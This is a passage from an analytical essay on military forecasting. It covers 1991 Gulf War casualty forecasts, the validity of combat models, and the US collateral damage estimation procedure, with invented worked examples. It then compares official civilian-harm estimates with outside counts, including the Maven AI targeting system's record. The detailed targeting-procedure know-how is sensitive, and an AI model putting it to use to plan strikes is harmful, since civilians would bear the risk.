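| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | December 1990 | 3,000–16,000, including 1,049–4,136 killed |
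| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
| US Army Personnel Command | February 1991 | 20,000 in the first five days |

Part of the error came from a change of plan. The early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack with a single Army corps and a Marine force. Partly because of concern about casualties, the Bush administration instead approved a flanking attack with two Army corps. The high forecasts may have helped to prevent the frontal attack, and nobody can know how accurate they would have been for it. But the change of plan does not explain the error in the official forecasts from December and February, which came after the decision and were still about 30 times too high.

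The forecasters also failed to foresee the long air campaign. *The Victor*, an official Air Force history (Jamieson, 2015), recounts that Posen and Epstein expected the ground war to last two to three weeks, but it took four days. Even Mearsheimer, whose forecast the press singled out for its accuracy, missed the air campaign. He used no combat model and based his judgment on the difference in quality between the two armies. An upper limit of 1,000 deaths was also easier to satisfy than a narrow range.

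Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War do not show that judgment beats calculation. Posen used casualty rates from Normandy and the Arab-Israeli wars as a rough baseline, and his estimate was still far too high. According to Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Trevor Dupuy, a military historian who built a combat model from historical data, came much closer than the Army's planners. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) describes how Dupuy gave a range for each of several possible campaigns, from a frontal assault to a long siege followed by a ground attack. The institute, which continues his work, has admitted that a few good forecasts may be luck. It calculates that a knowledgeable expert who is right two times in three would make three correct predictions in a row about 30% of the time.

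Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, argues that the surprise of the 1991 Gulf War was how low the coalition's losses were, because most people expected it to win. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the one-sided war of 1967. He argues that a large difference in skill and new technology reinforced each other, because modern weapons made Iraqi troops' mistakes far more damaging. In one battle, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits at very short range.

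Other scholars disagreed with Biddle. Daryl Press argued that better skill or better technology alone would have been enough, Thomas Keaney emphasized air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts emphasized the coalition's superior awareness of the situation. Biddle's strongest objection to Press is that earlier armies had been much more skilled than their enemies without achieving losses this low, so something new must have contributed. He also reran a battle in Janus, a US combat simulation, with less advanced American equipment, and American losses rose about tenfold. This result supports his theory only if Janus is accurate, which the war had put in doubt.

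A Janus forecast can also be wrong without an obvious error. Simulated troops perform at the American level unless the analyst deliberately introduces mistakes. An analyst who entered the correct number of Iraqi tanks and armor thickness but kept that default would have simulated a war against a much better army than Iraq's.

### The base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal (1991), two experienced modelers, warned in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the military was becoming dependent on its combat models without doing enough to find out whether they were valid. They drafted the paper in 1990 and finished revising it days before the ground offensive began, so it was not a reaction to the failed forecasts.

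Critics of combat models complained mainly about the lack of evidence behind them. The Pentagon spent heavily on data about enemy forces but little on testing assumptions about how combat works. Some models predicted loss rates far higher than any army had ever suffered. Organizations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or because it agreed with a senior officer's impressions. When policymakers asked in 1989 how few divisions NATO needed to cover its front, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and the presenters did not at first mention any uncertainty. In November 1990, when an attack on Iraqi forces was under discussion, most available models focused on defense.

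Davis and Blumenthal also objected that many models calculated losses in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes buried in the data. They noted that historical battles show no relationship between raw numbers and victory, but that the results make more sense after an analyst adjusts for terrain, preparation, training and organization. Often nobody knows the value of these factors until after the battle, so a model may explain a past war well and still predict the next one poorly.

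Others had complained before them. The Dupuy Institute's post *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) recounts that John Stockfisch called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to collecting evidence. In 1980, GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "in a relatively primitive state". The dispute was still going in 2018, when three analysts published an article in the journal Phalanx that was partly a rebuttal of the institute's post, as the institute acknowledged in its reply.

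Davis and Blumenthal wanted the military to keep using models, but wanted analysts to use them to explore possibilities, not as "answer machines". They proposed a Pentagon office to sponsor historical research, experiments and comparisons between models. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) was still urging modelers to take uncertainty seriously from the outset, which he observed went against common practice in organizations.

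They warn that although good analysts in small teams know the weaknesses of their models and can work around them, people who use someone else's model as a "black box" are much more likely to make serious mistakes. In mosaic warfare, a junior leader relying on the control system would be using such a black box. Replacing the simulation with machine learning would not remove the problem if engineers trained the software on simulated battles.

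### When a good ranking is enough

Defenders of combat models can reply that commanders mostly need to compare plans, which takes discrimination but not calibration. If a model gives two plans for the radar strike an 85% and a 75% chance of success, and the true chances are 65% and 55%, the commander who picks the first plan has still picked the better one. This is a good defense when the commander has to attack with one of the two plans and the model's errors affect both about equally. For example, a weapons table that overrates a missile has little effect on the choice between two routes if both plans use that missile.

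The defense fails when the errors favor one option. Davis and Blumenthal found that methods which gave each type of unit a fixed combat score always ranked light infantry poorly, although more detailed studies that accounted for terrain could show it to be highly cost-effective for some missions. Military officers also disagreed about whether to cut the A-10 attack aircraft first or last. Running more simulations could not resolve the disagreement, because most or all of the models omitted known effects of air power, and the omissions differed between models. Uneven errors seem most likely in comparisons of unfamiliar combinations of units, which mosaic warfare depends on.

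A fixed risk threshold also requires calibration. If the commander insists on at least a 70% chance of success, the plans rated at 85% and 75% both qualify, even though the true chance of each is below 70%. An error that inflates the score of every attack plan no longer cancels out when the commander compares attacking with waiting, because it does not inflate the value of waiting. The error also leads the commander to underestimate civilian deaths per radar destroyed, even if the separate estimate of civilian harm per attempt is perfect. If each attempt kills two civilians on average, an 80% chance of success means 2.5 deaths for every radar destroyed, and a 60% chance means 3.3.

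Searching through many plans makes a threshold even less reliable. Suppose the commander requires an 80% chance of success, and the control system generates the 100 plans from the earlier example, each with a true chance of 70%. There is about a 90% chance that at least one will appear to qualify. A commander could protect against this by testing the chosen plan again with a separate model, or by requiring a higher score when the software has searched more plans, but neither would correct an error that all the models share.

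## How the US estimates civilian harm before a strike

The third figure on the label, two expected civilian deaths, would come from collateral damage estimation (CDE) rather than a combat model. US analysts use CDE to estimate the danger to civilians and civilian objects near a target. They mostly measure distances, look up values in tables and multiply a few numbers.

Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction 3160.01, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, governs the procedure. The Pentagon has released two editions, from 2009 and 2015. Defense Daily describes a later edition, C, as classified, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites edition E, dated July 31, 2024. The school still teaches five levels of analysis with almost the same names as in 2015, so the basic structure has probably survived, but the thresholds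 and formulas may have changed.

Unlike the Army's command manual, the instruction puts civilian harm in its own category, "risk of collateral damage", alongside risk to mission and risk to force. Before any strike, someone must answer five questions. Is the target positively identified? Is anything civilian within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method avoid the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a more senior person have to decide?

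### The collateral effects radius

At the first four levels, the analyst measures the distance from the aimpoint, or from the edge of the target, to the nearest civilian object. The analyst then compares it with the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a given weapon may harm civilians or civilian objects. If nothing civilian lies inside the radius, the result is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst moves up a level.

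The radius combines the reach of the weapon's most dangerous effect with an allowance for error. Suppose 90% of weapons land within 8 meters of the aimpoint, and the target's true position is within 6 meters of its recorded coordinates 90% of the time. The total error is √(8² + 6²) = 10 meters.

A joint technical group on munitions effectiveness calculates the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. To be cautious, it rounds them up and, for guided bombs, assumes the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead. The radii appear in separate tables on a classified network.

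For most of the procedure, the radius marks the distance beyond which a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform, on open rolling terrain, has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stand just outside the radius and each has a 5% chance of such a wound, the strike will seriously wound one of them on average, yet it still counts as "low" and nobody calculates a casualty estimate. A slide in the Joint Staff lawyers' briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists casualties at the first four levels as "NO". A commander who learned the method from that slide would think it gives more assurance against casualties than it does.

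### The five levels

| Level | What the analyst asks | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within the radius of the farthest-reaching conventional weapon? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within the largest radius for guided weapons? | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within the radius of this particular warhead and fuze? | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius, with the stated fuze |
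| 4 | Would the blast damage nearby buildings if the warhead exploded underground or inside the target? | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties are likely? | Depends on a limit set for the operation |

Level 2 applies only to guided weapons, so analysts considering artillery or unguided bombs go straight from Level 1 to Level 3.

The fuze determines what is most likely to hurt people. A bomb that explodes on the surface throws fragments a long way. A bomb with a delayed fuze enters the ground before exploding, so the ground absorbs most of the fragments, although the explosion also throws debris from the crater. A fuze that sets off an artillery shell in the air reduces the danger to people inside buildings but increases it for anyone outdoors.

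Level 4 tests for structural damage to buildings instead of wounds, with a threshold of less than 1% damage from blast. This assumes that civilians are indoors, where falling structures are the main danger. If a known outdoor gathering place, such as a market, lies within the Level 3 radius, the strike goes to Level 5. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that debris thrown by the blast has proved a significant hazard in operations and that its effects "have not been characterized".

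Suppose an apartment block stands 70 meters from the enemy radar, and the radii (invented for this example) are 800 meters at Level 1, 500 at Level 2, 300 at Level 3 (120 with a delayed fuze) and 60 at Level 4. The strike is rated "high" at the first three levels because the block is inside the radius, and "low" at Level 4 because the block is outside it. The commander may attack, but only with a particular warhead and a delayed fuze. If the block were 31 meters away, the strike would go to Level 5.

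Some targets require a Level 5 estimate no matter how far away civilians live. These include "dual-use" buildings, which serve both military and civilian purposes, and sites where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields. A chemical plant also requires one if the strike could release a toxic cloud.

Analysts can also move the aimpoint away from civilians or, because most fragments fly forward along the weapon's path, recommend a direction of attack. These changes can make the strike less likely to succeed. The missile in the earlier example needed to land within 10 meters of the radar and had a 50% chance of doing so. Moving its aimpoint 10 meters to the side lowers that chance to about 31%.

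When there is little time, aircrew or forward observers may make a rougher estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" and warn that it increases the risk.

### The casualty calculation

At Level 5, analysts calculate a figure for each affected building or outdoor area and add them up:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

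The affected area is the total floor area multiplied by the fraction inside the radius, which the analyst estimates to the nearest 5%. Population density comes from a table for the country or region. The table lists types of building, such as houses, schools, hospitals and places of worship, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Analysts can substitute better local intelligence if they have it.

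The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, and is either 1 or 0.25. It is 1 for people outdoors. For an ordinary building, it is 1 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

The inputs in this example are invented. The apartment block has two floors, each 200 by 30 feet, totaling 12,000 square feet. It stands end-on to the radar, with its nearest wall 31 meters from the aimpoint. The Level 4 radius is 60 meters, so about half the block is inside it, but no part is within 30 meters of the aimpoint. The density table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night.

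By day the estimate is 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 3 casualties. At night it is 6 × 5 × 0.25 = 7.5, which the analyst rounds up to 8.

If displaced families have moved in and the true density is twice the value in the table, the estimates double to 6 by day and 15 at night. If the density is correct but the planners move the aimpoint two meters closer to the block, the nearest wall falls inside the inner half of the radius. The casualty factor then rises from 0.25 to 1 and the estimates quadruple, although the danger to the residents has hardly changed.

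| Assumption | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3 | 8 |
| Twice the population density | 6 | 15 |
| Aimpoint two meters closer | 12 | 30 |

Population density is probably the weakest input, because people move during a war. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used very old census figures.

Changes in the rules can also change the estimate. In 2009, analysts without a specific count from intelligence had to count everyone in a dual-use building as a casualty, even if the weapon would affect only a small part of it. Since 2015 they have counted only the people in the part within the weapon's radius. For a large ministry building with 40 people spread evenly through it and a quarter of its area inside the radius, the estimate would fall from 40 to 10.

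The formula estimates total casualties, counting the dead and injured together. Describing the result as "2 civilian deaths expected" would require a further assumption about how many of the casualties die. The result is also not a true average, because it combines cautious radii with a crude casualty factor and leaves out several ways in which a strike can go wrong. The Joint Chiefs warn against presenting it as a precise "casualty count".

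### What the method leaves out

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the method's main limits:

- It assumes that weapons work as designed, so it leaves out malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and last-minute changes of tactics by the operator.
- It leaves out civilians whose presence nobody can predict, such as people walking down the street or driving past.
- It leaves out secondary explosions, for example from a weapons cache or fuel tanks at the target.
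- It leaves out the extra artillery rounds that observers use to mark a target or correct their aim.
- Its radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and may be much too small for flat, open ground.
- It does not require an estimate for tank guns, machine guns or aircraft cannon of up to 105 mm.

The 2009 list did not include secondary explosions, which can outweigh everything in the formula. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in a building in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died, according to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily.

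Misidentified targets are not on either list, because the procedure starts with a target that has already been identified. The analyst checks that someone has positively identified the target and must stop the analysis if nobody has, but is not responsible for whether the identification is correct. Yet both editions note that, according to feedback from operations, misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents.

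A "low" result therefore describes the weapon's effects near the aimpoint, and does not show that the target is what the commander believes it to be. Suppose analysts mistake an isolated farmhouse for the radar's control post, and a family of eight is inside. Because no other buildings are nearby, the strike is rated "low" at Level 1, the safest possible result. No estimate includes the family, because the method counts people inside a target only if analysts know that civilians use it or are being held there by the enemy. If one in 20 such targets were a home with eight people inside, strikes with no predicted casualties would hit an average of 0.4 civilians each.

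### Who approves the strike, and the cut-off value

Until 2018, the casualty estimate also determined who could approve a strike. Each operation's rules of engagement could set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the highest estimate a commander could accept without higher approval. A strike was "CDE 5 low" if its estimate was at or below this value and "CDE 5 high" if it was above. The secretary of defense or the president had to approve "CDE 5 high" strikes unless they had delegated that authority.

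With a cut-off of 10, the original estimates for the apartment block are "low" at any hour. If the density doubles, the strike is still "low" but restricted to "day attack only". If the aimpoint moves two meters closer, both estimates exceed 10 and the decision may go to Washington. A "low" estimate could still mean many casualties, since 29 was "low" when the cut-off was 30.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran a Predator drone operations cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that the cut-off for expected civilian casualties dates to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. He said a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four people near him might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. US Central Command then agreed on limits in advance so that commanders would not have to argue over each strike. The limit was 30 in the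 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules were loosened at the end of 2016.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off from the methodology in 2018. A spokesman said the department had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". Gersten objected that a fixed number cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat. In the campaign against the Islamic State, he sometimes asked permission to exceed the cut-off. He said General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, told him every time to use his own judgment. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero went far beyond what international law requires and prolonged the war, giving the enemy more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco thought the cut-off served little purpose because nobody checked the estimates against actual deaths.

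Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the cut-off because it forced officials to discuss, before a campaign, how much civilian harm they would accept. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less harm. That evidence is hard to interpret because the rules loosened as the fighting moved into the crowded city of Mosul, and fighting there would have raised civilian deaths anyway.

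Deptula's argument is mainly against setting the cut-off at zero. Garlasco's is more serious, but removing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem he raises. Commanders must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive, and they may base that judgment on the same unreliable estimate. Gersten's experience suggests that the cut-off worked more as a checkpoint than as a limit. A checkpoint that every request passes may still be useful if it makes commanders explain themselves or discourages weak requests, but his account doesn't show whether it did either.

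### Software and AI

An analyst can do the whole calculation by hand. In the Joint Targeting School's practical exam, students get 90 minutes with an electronic format or worksheet and 105 minutes with a calculator.

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs authorized two programs for estimating civilian harm, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. The Pentagon later used Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation (DCiDE), then built it into the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which it says made the process more streamlined and automated. The Joint Targeting School still lists DCiDE among its course materials in 2026. The course's introduction to automation lasts one hour, comes after the exams and is not tested, so a newly qualified analyst may know the method much better than the software.

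The syllabus does not mention AI, though this does not show whether military commands use it. The formula does not need machine learning, but machine learning might improve its inputs. Software could classify buildings in satellite images or estimate how many people are inside them. Garlasco described working with a US university on tools that would help the Pentagon use cellphone data to see when people were in a target area. This could be a great improvement on an old census, but any errors would pass directly into the estimate. If the software missed half the residents, perhaps because young children don't carry phones, the casualty estimate would be half what it should be.

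## How civilian harm estimates compare with what happened

Every collateral damage estimate is a forecast that investigators could check. If analysts expect three casualties in an apartment block beside a targeted radar, investigators can go there after the strike and count the dead and injured. One count would prove little, but with several hundred they could tell whether strikes with an estimate of three cause about three casualties on average, and how often strikes rated "low" hurt civilians.

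A fair test of civilian harm estimates needs a prediction recorded before each strike and a count of the actual harm by people who have no stake in that prediction. It also has to include strikes that nobody complained about, because looking only at disasters cannot show how often the method fails.

No comparison of civilian harm estimates with actual harm appears to be public. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018), which the researcher Larry Lewis co-wrote, said that collateral damage estimation (CDE) had "never been calibrated with real world data". It recommended a study to compare estimates with results, as a Joint Staff study had done in 2010. In early 2021, Lewis told Defense Daily that nothing had come of the recommendation because nobody in the Pentagon championed the work and it had no dedicated resources. A study might even have given commanders more freedom by identifying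 situations in which CDE overestimates the danger.

US Central Command told the same outlet that CDE is a deliberate process that trained analysts carry out, not an algorithm or a computer program. That is true, but a human process can also be consistently wrong, and it is just as easy to test.

Much of the data needed to compare estimates with outcomes should already exist. Since 2019 the Joint Chiefs have required commanders to assess collateral damage after a strike, and analysts compare the result with the original estimate, according to McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND Corporation assessment that Congress required. But the later count may be less accurate than the estimate. Suppose analysts predict 100 deaths from a series of strikes that kill 300 people. If the military finds only one death in ten,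 it will record 30. The estimate will then seem more than three times too high, although it was only a third of the true toll, and using these data to adjust the estimation method would make it less accurate.

### Two forecasts of no civilians

In at least two cases, both the military's expectation before the strike and a credible count of the dead are public. On March 20, 2017, US forces bombed a former school in Mansourah, near the Syrian city of Raqqa, because they believed that 30 Islamic State fighters were using it. The US-led Coalition told Human Rights Watch that it had observed the site several times beforehand and concluded that there was no civilian activity. In fact, families had taken refuge there. *Civilian Casualties: Lessons from the Battle for Raqqa* (Irving, 2022) recounts that Human Rights Watch interviewed survivors and listed 40 of the dead by name. The military at first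 dismissed reports of civilian deaths because its images of the rubble showed none, but it accepted them after receiving the new evidence.

The other case is the Mosul strike three days earlier, in which a bomb aimed at two snipers set off hidden explosives. Observation of the area had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be in the building, although the documents conflict on whether the risk was high. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Planners made no new estimate, not even an informal one, because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 meters. The United States later accepted that it had killed 105 civilians. The investigating general concluded that the officer who approved the strike would have refused if he had known civilians were there.

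These cases show that a forecast of no civilian harm can be badly wrong. But they became public because they went so wrong, and we therefore cannot tell from them whether such forecasts fail once in ten strikes or once in a thousand.

### The ground survey and the casualty files

The best evidence on how often air strikes killed civilians comes from *The Uncounted*, which the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published in The New York Times Magazine in 2017. They tried to identify every air strike in three areas of northern Iraq that the Islamic State had controlled, and found 103. They visited the sites, interviewed witnesses and asked the Coalition about each location. About one in five of the Coalition strikes had killed civilians. The Coalition's own figures implied one in 157, so the survey's rate was about 31 times as high.

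If the 103 strikes were a random sample, the margin of error would put the rate between about 13% and 29%, and even 13% is 20 times the official rate. But the sample was not random, and the three areas may have been unusually dangerous for civilians. Investigators are also more likely to overlook a bomb that fell in a field than one that destroyed a house, which would make the rate look too high. Still, Khan and Gopal found about 20 deadly strikes, so they would have had to miss some 3,000 harmless ones for the official rate to be right in those areas.

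The survey is strong evidence against the official count of deadly strikes. It is weaker evidence against collateral damage estimation (CDE), because Khan and Gopal did not have the estimate for each strike, and planners might have expected and accepted some of the deaths.

In 2021, The New York Times published Khan's study of the military's own casualty assessments. According to Renner's *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*, the newspaper had obtained 1,311 of 2,866 reports on possible civilian casualties in the war against the Islamic State, and the military had judged 216 of the 1,311 credible. Khan compared files with what survivors and witnesses told her at the sites. Because each file begins with an allegation, researchers cannot use the collection to calculate a rate of civilian deaths per strike, but it helps explain what went wrong.

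Renner, a professor at the Air War College, objects that the 103 sites are few compared with the more than 118,000 munitions that Coalition aircraft used through 2019. This objection is weak because a sample of 103 can describe a very large campaign if its strikes are typical, and one strike may use several munitions. His stronger argument is that readers need to know what the bombing was meant to stop. He cites an estimate that the Islamic State killed more than 23,000 civilians in Iraq between April 2014 and October 2016. That figure is relevant to whether the air war was justified, but not to whether the military correctly estimated the civilian harm it caused.

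### Raqqa

The Coalition and its Syrian partners captured Raqqa from the Islamic State between June and October 2017. Airwars (2019) and Amnesty International concluded that Coalition strikes had killed at least 1,600 civilians in the battle. The Coalition had admitted 159 deaths at the time and later raised its figure to 178.

Amnesty's researchers spent about two months in the city, visited more than 200 strike locations and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. Over 3,000 volunteers used satellite images to date the destruction of buildings. Airwars contributed a database of local reports and social media posts. Together the two groups collected the names of more than 1,000 people killed, of which Amnesty verified 641 on the ground. The verified deaths alone are four times the number the Coalition had admitted.

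RAND's researchers found several reasons why planners did not foresee the deaths. Most strikes were not planned well in advance. Syrian fighters pinned down by snipers called for help, often leaving US planners only minutes to look for civilians. The Coalition had few intelligence sources in the city and relied on aerial surveillance, which cannot show who is in a basement. The Syrian forces were short of fighters and would often rather have a whole building destroyed than search it for one sniper.

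On September 25, 2017, an air strike destroyed a five-story residential building where four families were sheltering in the basement. At least 32 civilians died, 20 of them children. The Coalition dismissed the report of their deaths as "non credible".

The military also missed civilians when it counted casualties after a strike. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigations found civilian casualties. Aerial video had missed them in 19 of those cases. In the campaign against the Islamic State, military sources helped to identify 168 of 191 confirmed incidents, yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of the casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. RAND's explanation is that the military is good at noticing when a strike hits a few people in the open or in a vehicle, but tends to miss people inside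 buildings, where a strike usually kills many more.

Officially, the military accepts a report if it is "more likely than not" that civilians were hurt, which officials interpret as a probability of 51%. But RAND found that in practice, reviewers often rejected reports of deaths inside buildings unless military images showed casualties. If video misses such deaths nine times in ten, the absence of visible casualties is only weak evidence that nobody died.

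### Which errors CDE could catch

Estimates of civilian harm can go wrong because planners misjudge the blast, don't see the civilians, or misidentify the target. The technical group could catch many errors about the blast, since CDE radii predict what a weapon does. If buildings outside the Level 4 radius kept collapsing, the group could enlarge the radius. Secondary explosions are harder to predict because they depend on what the enemy has stored in the building. They contributed to the harm in Mosul and in an air attack on an industrial district in the Iraqi town of Hawijah, which PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) examines.

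CDE can account for unseen civilians only in part. A comparison with past strikes could show that buildings in a besieged city hold, say, twice as many people as the density table assumes, and analysts could then raise the estimate for every building. They still could not use CDE to learn that four families are in a particular basement. Failure to count unseen civilians was probably very important in the fighting against the Islamic State. Airwars' *UK Inquiry into Mosul and Raqqa 2018* (2018) found that most credibly reported civilian deaths in those two cities involved damaged or destroyed buildings where people lived, had taken shelter or were held by the Islamic State. That finding does not distinguish residents whom planners missed from those whose deaths they expected.

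Collateral damage estimation (CDE) assumes that the target has been correctly identified, so it cannot detect a misidentification. The best-known recent example of such an error is the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. In Khan and Gopal's survey, about half of the strikes that killed civilians had no discernible Islamic State target nearby.

Estimates of how often misidentification causes civilian harm differ widely. The Joint Chiefs' instruction on collateral damage estimation attributes most collateral damage incidents to it. Khan's 2021 New York Times article, *Hidden Files Bare Military Failures in Deadly Strikes*, reported that the military had found misidentification in only 4% of its cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

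Some of the disagreement may come from how reviewers classify the cases. If a family dies in a house that analysts took for a headquarters, one reviewer may record a misidentified target and another may record undetected civilians. The choice matters because a better density table might help with undetected civilians but would not prevent misidentified targets.

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, software from Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting effort, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that a survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The software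 correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the people who decided to attack it were wrong about who was inside.

### Official objections to outside counts

The Coalition's main reply to the Raqqa count was that many allegations did not match its strike records. It said it had already assessed or could not match 43 of Amnesty's 86 new allegations, and it asked for more information on the rest. Checking allegations against strike records is a reasonable first step, since a death far from any Coalition strike must have another cause, but it works only if the records are complete. An operator told RAND's researchers that data were missing, "but I can't tell you how much". RAND also found that staff typed some strike logs by hand and that one official had to fly to another country to retrieve a database.

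A better objection is that some deaths may be attributed to the wrong force. In a city under attack from several directions, a witness may know that a shell killed a neighbor without knowing who fired it. One Airwars researcher described the Raqqa victims as killed by the Coalition "and its proxies on the ground", so the total may include some deaths that the Coalition's partners caused. Yet the Coalition fired at least 21,000 munitions into the city in four months, and Airwars and Amnesty attribute most of the destruction to its air and artillery strikes. Correcting such errors could lower the figure of 1,600 but is unlikely to remove most of the difference.

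Officials also point to the Islamic State's use of human shields. Its fighters forced civilians into front-line positions and share the blame for those deaths. But Amnesty International replies that the Coalition knew about this tactic long before the battle. The Coalition should therefore have raised its estimates of civilian harm, so the tactic does not excuse a forecast that no civilians were present.

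In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted civilian deaths in three incidents from the 2025 strikes in Yemen, all of which Airwars, an outside monitor, had referred to it. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) compares the figures. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths from a series of strikes on the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had counted at least 84, and five from a strike on a home in Sanaa, where Airwars had counted three or four. Airwars worked mostly from local reports, and both of its counts were very close to the official ones.

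The agreement between the Pentagon and Airwars covers only the three incidents that the Pentagon accepted. The Pentagon counted 153 deaths in those incidents, including 68 at a detention center. Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents over the whole campaign. The two therefore disagree mainly about which incidents to accept, and much less about how many people died in each.

### The school in Minab

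On the first day of the US war with Iran in February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at at least 168, including over 100 children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation. Amnesty analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the military compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

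The images make an outdated target file a plausible explanation. If planners believed the building still belonged to the base, they misidentified the target, and the school would have counted as part of the target in the CDE. If they aimed at the base and the missile missed, the failure was in delivery, but an analyst who knew about the school should have flagged it because it was so close. The images do not show what the target file contained or which aimpoint the planners chose, so they cannot by themselves establish which happened.

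They also cannot establish whether AI played a part. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. This makes it likely that Maven handled some of the data for the Minab strike, but not that it proposed the school as a target. An outdated entry on a list that people maintained by hand could also have made the school a target.

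The number of strikes is a concern in itself. If one target file in a thousand were out of date, a campaign of 13,500 strikes would hit 13 or 14 wrong targets. Planners who work through the list faster have less time to find the outdated files.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of what happened to civilians in Somalia after the US military introduced Maven there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle Airbase to December 2017, relying on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The analysis compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

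| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap of about that size roughly a quarter of the time.

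The design cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes could have increased the number of strikes and the danger of each one without any new software. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

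Airwars' data have limits too. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, the group's count of US strikes is too high because it includes attacks by other forces. The comparison would still hold if these attacks made up the same share of the records in both periods, but that is not a safe assumption in a war with so many forces involved. Many reports also have little evidence behind them. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 deaths in incidents that it considers confirmed or fairly well supported, and another 89 to 98 that rest on a single source.

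Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Manson's book reports that the early software's detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. Those accuracy rates may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

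Palantir, which supplies the current Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The reply that Bot Mutiny quotes includes no figures that would test this claim. The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon.

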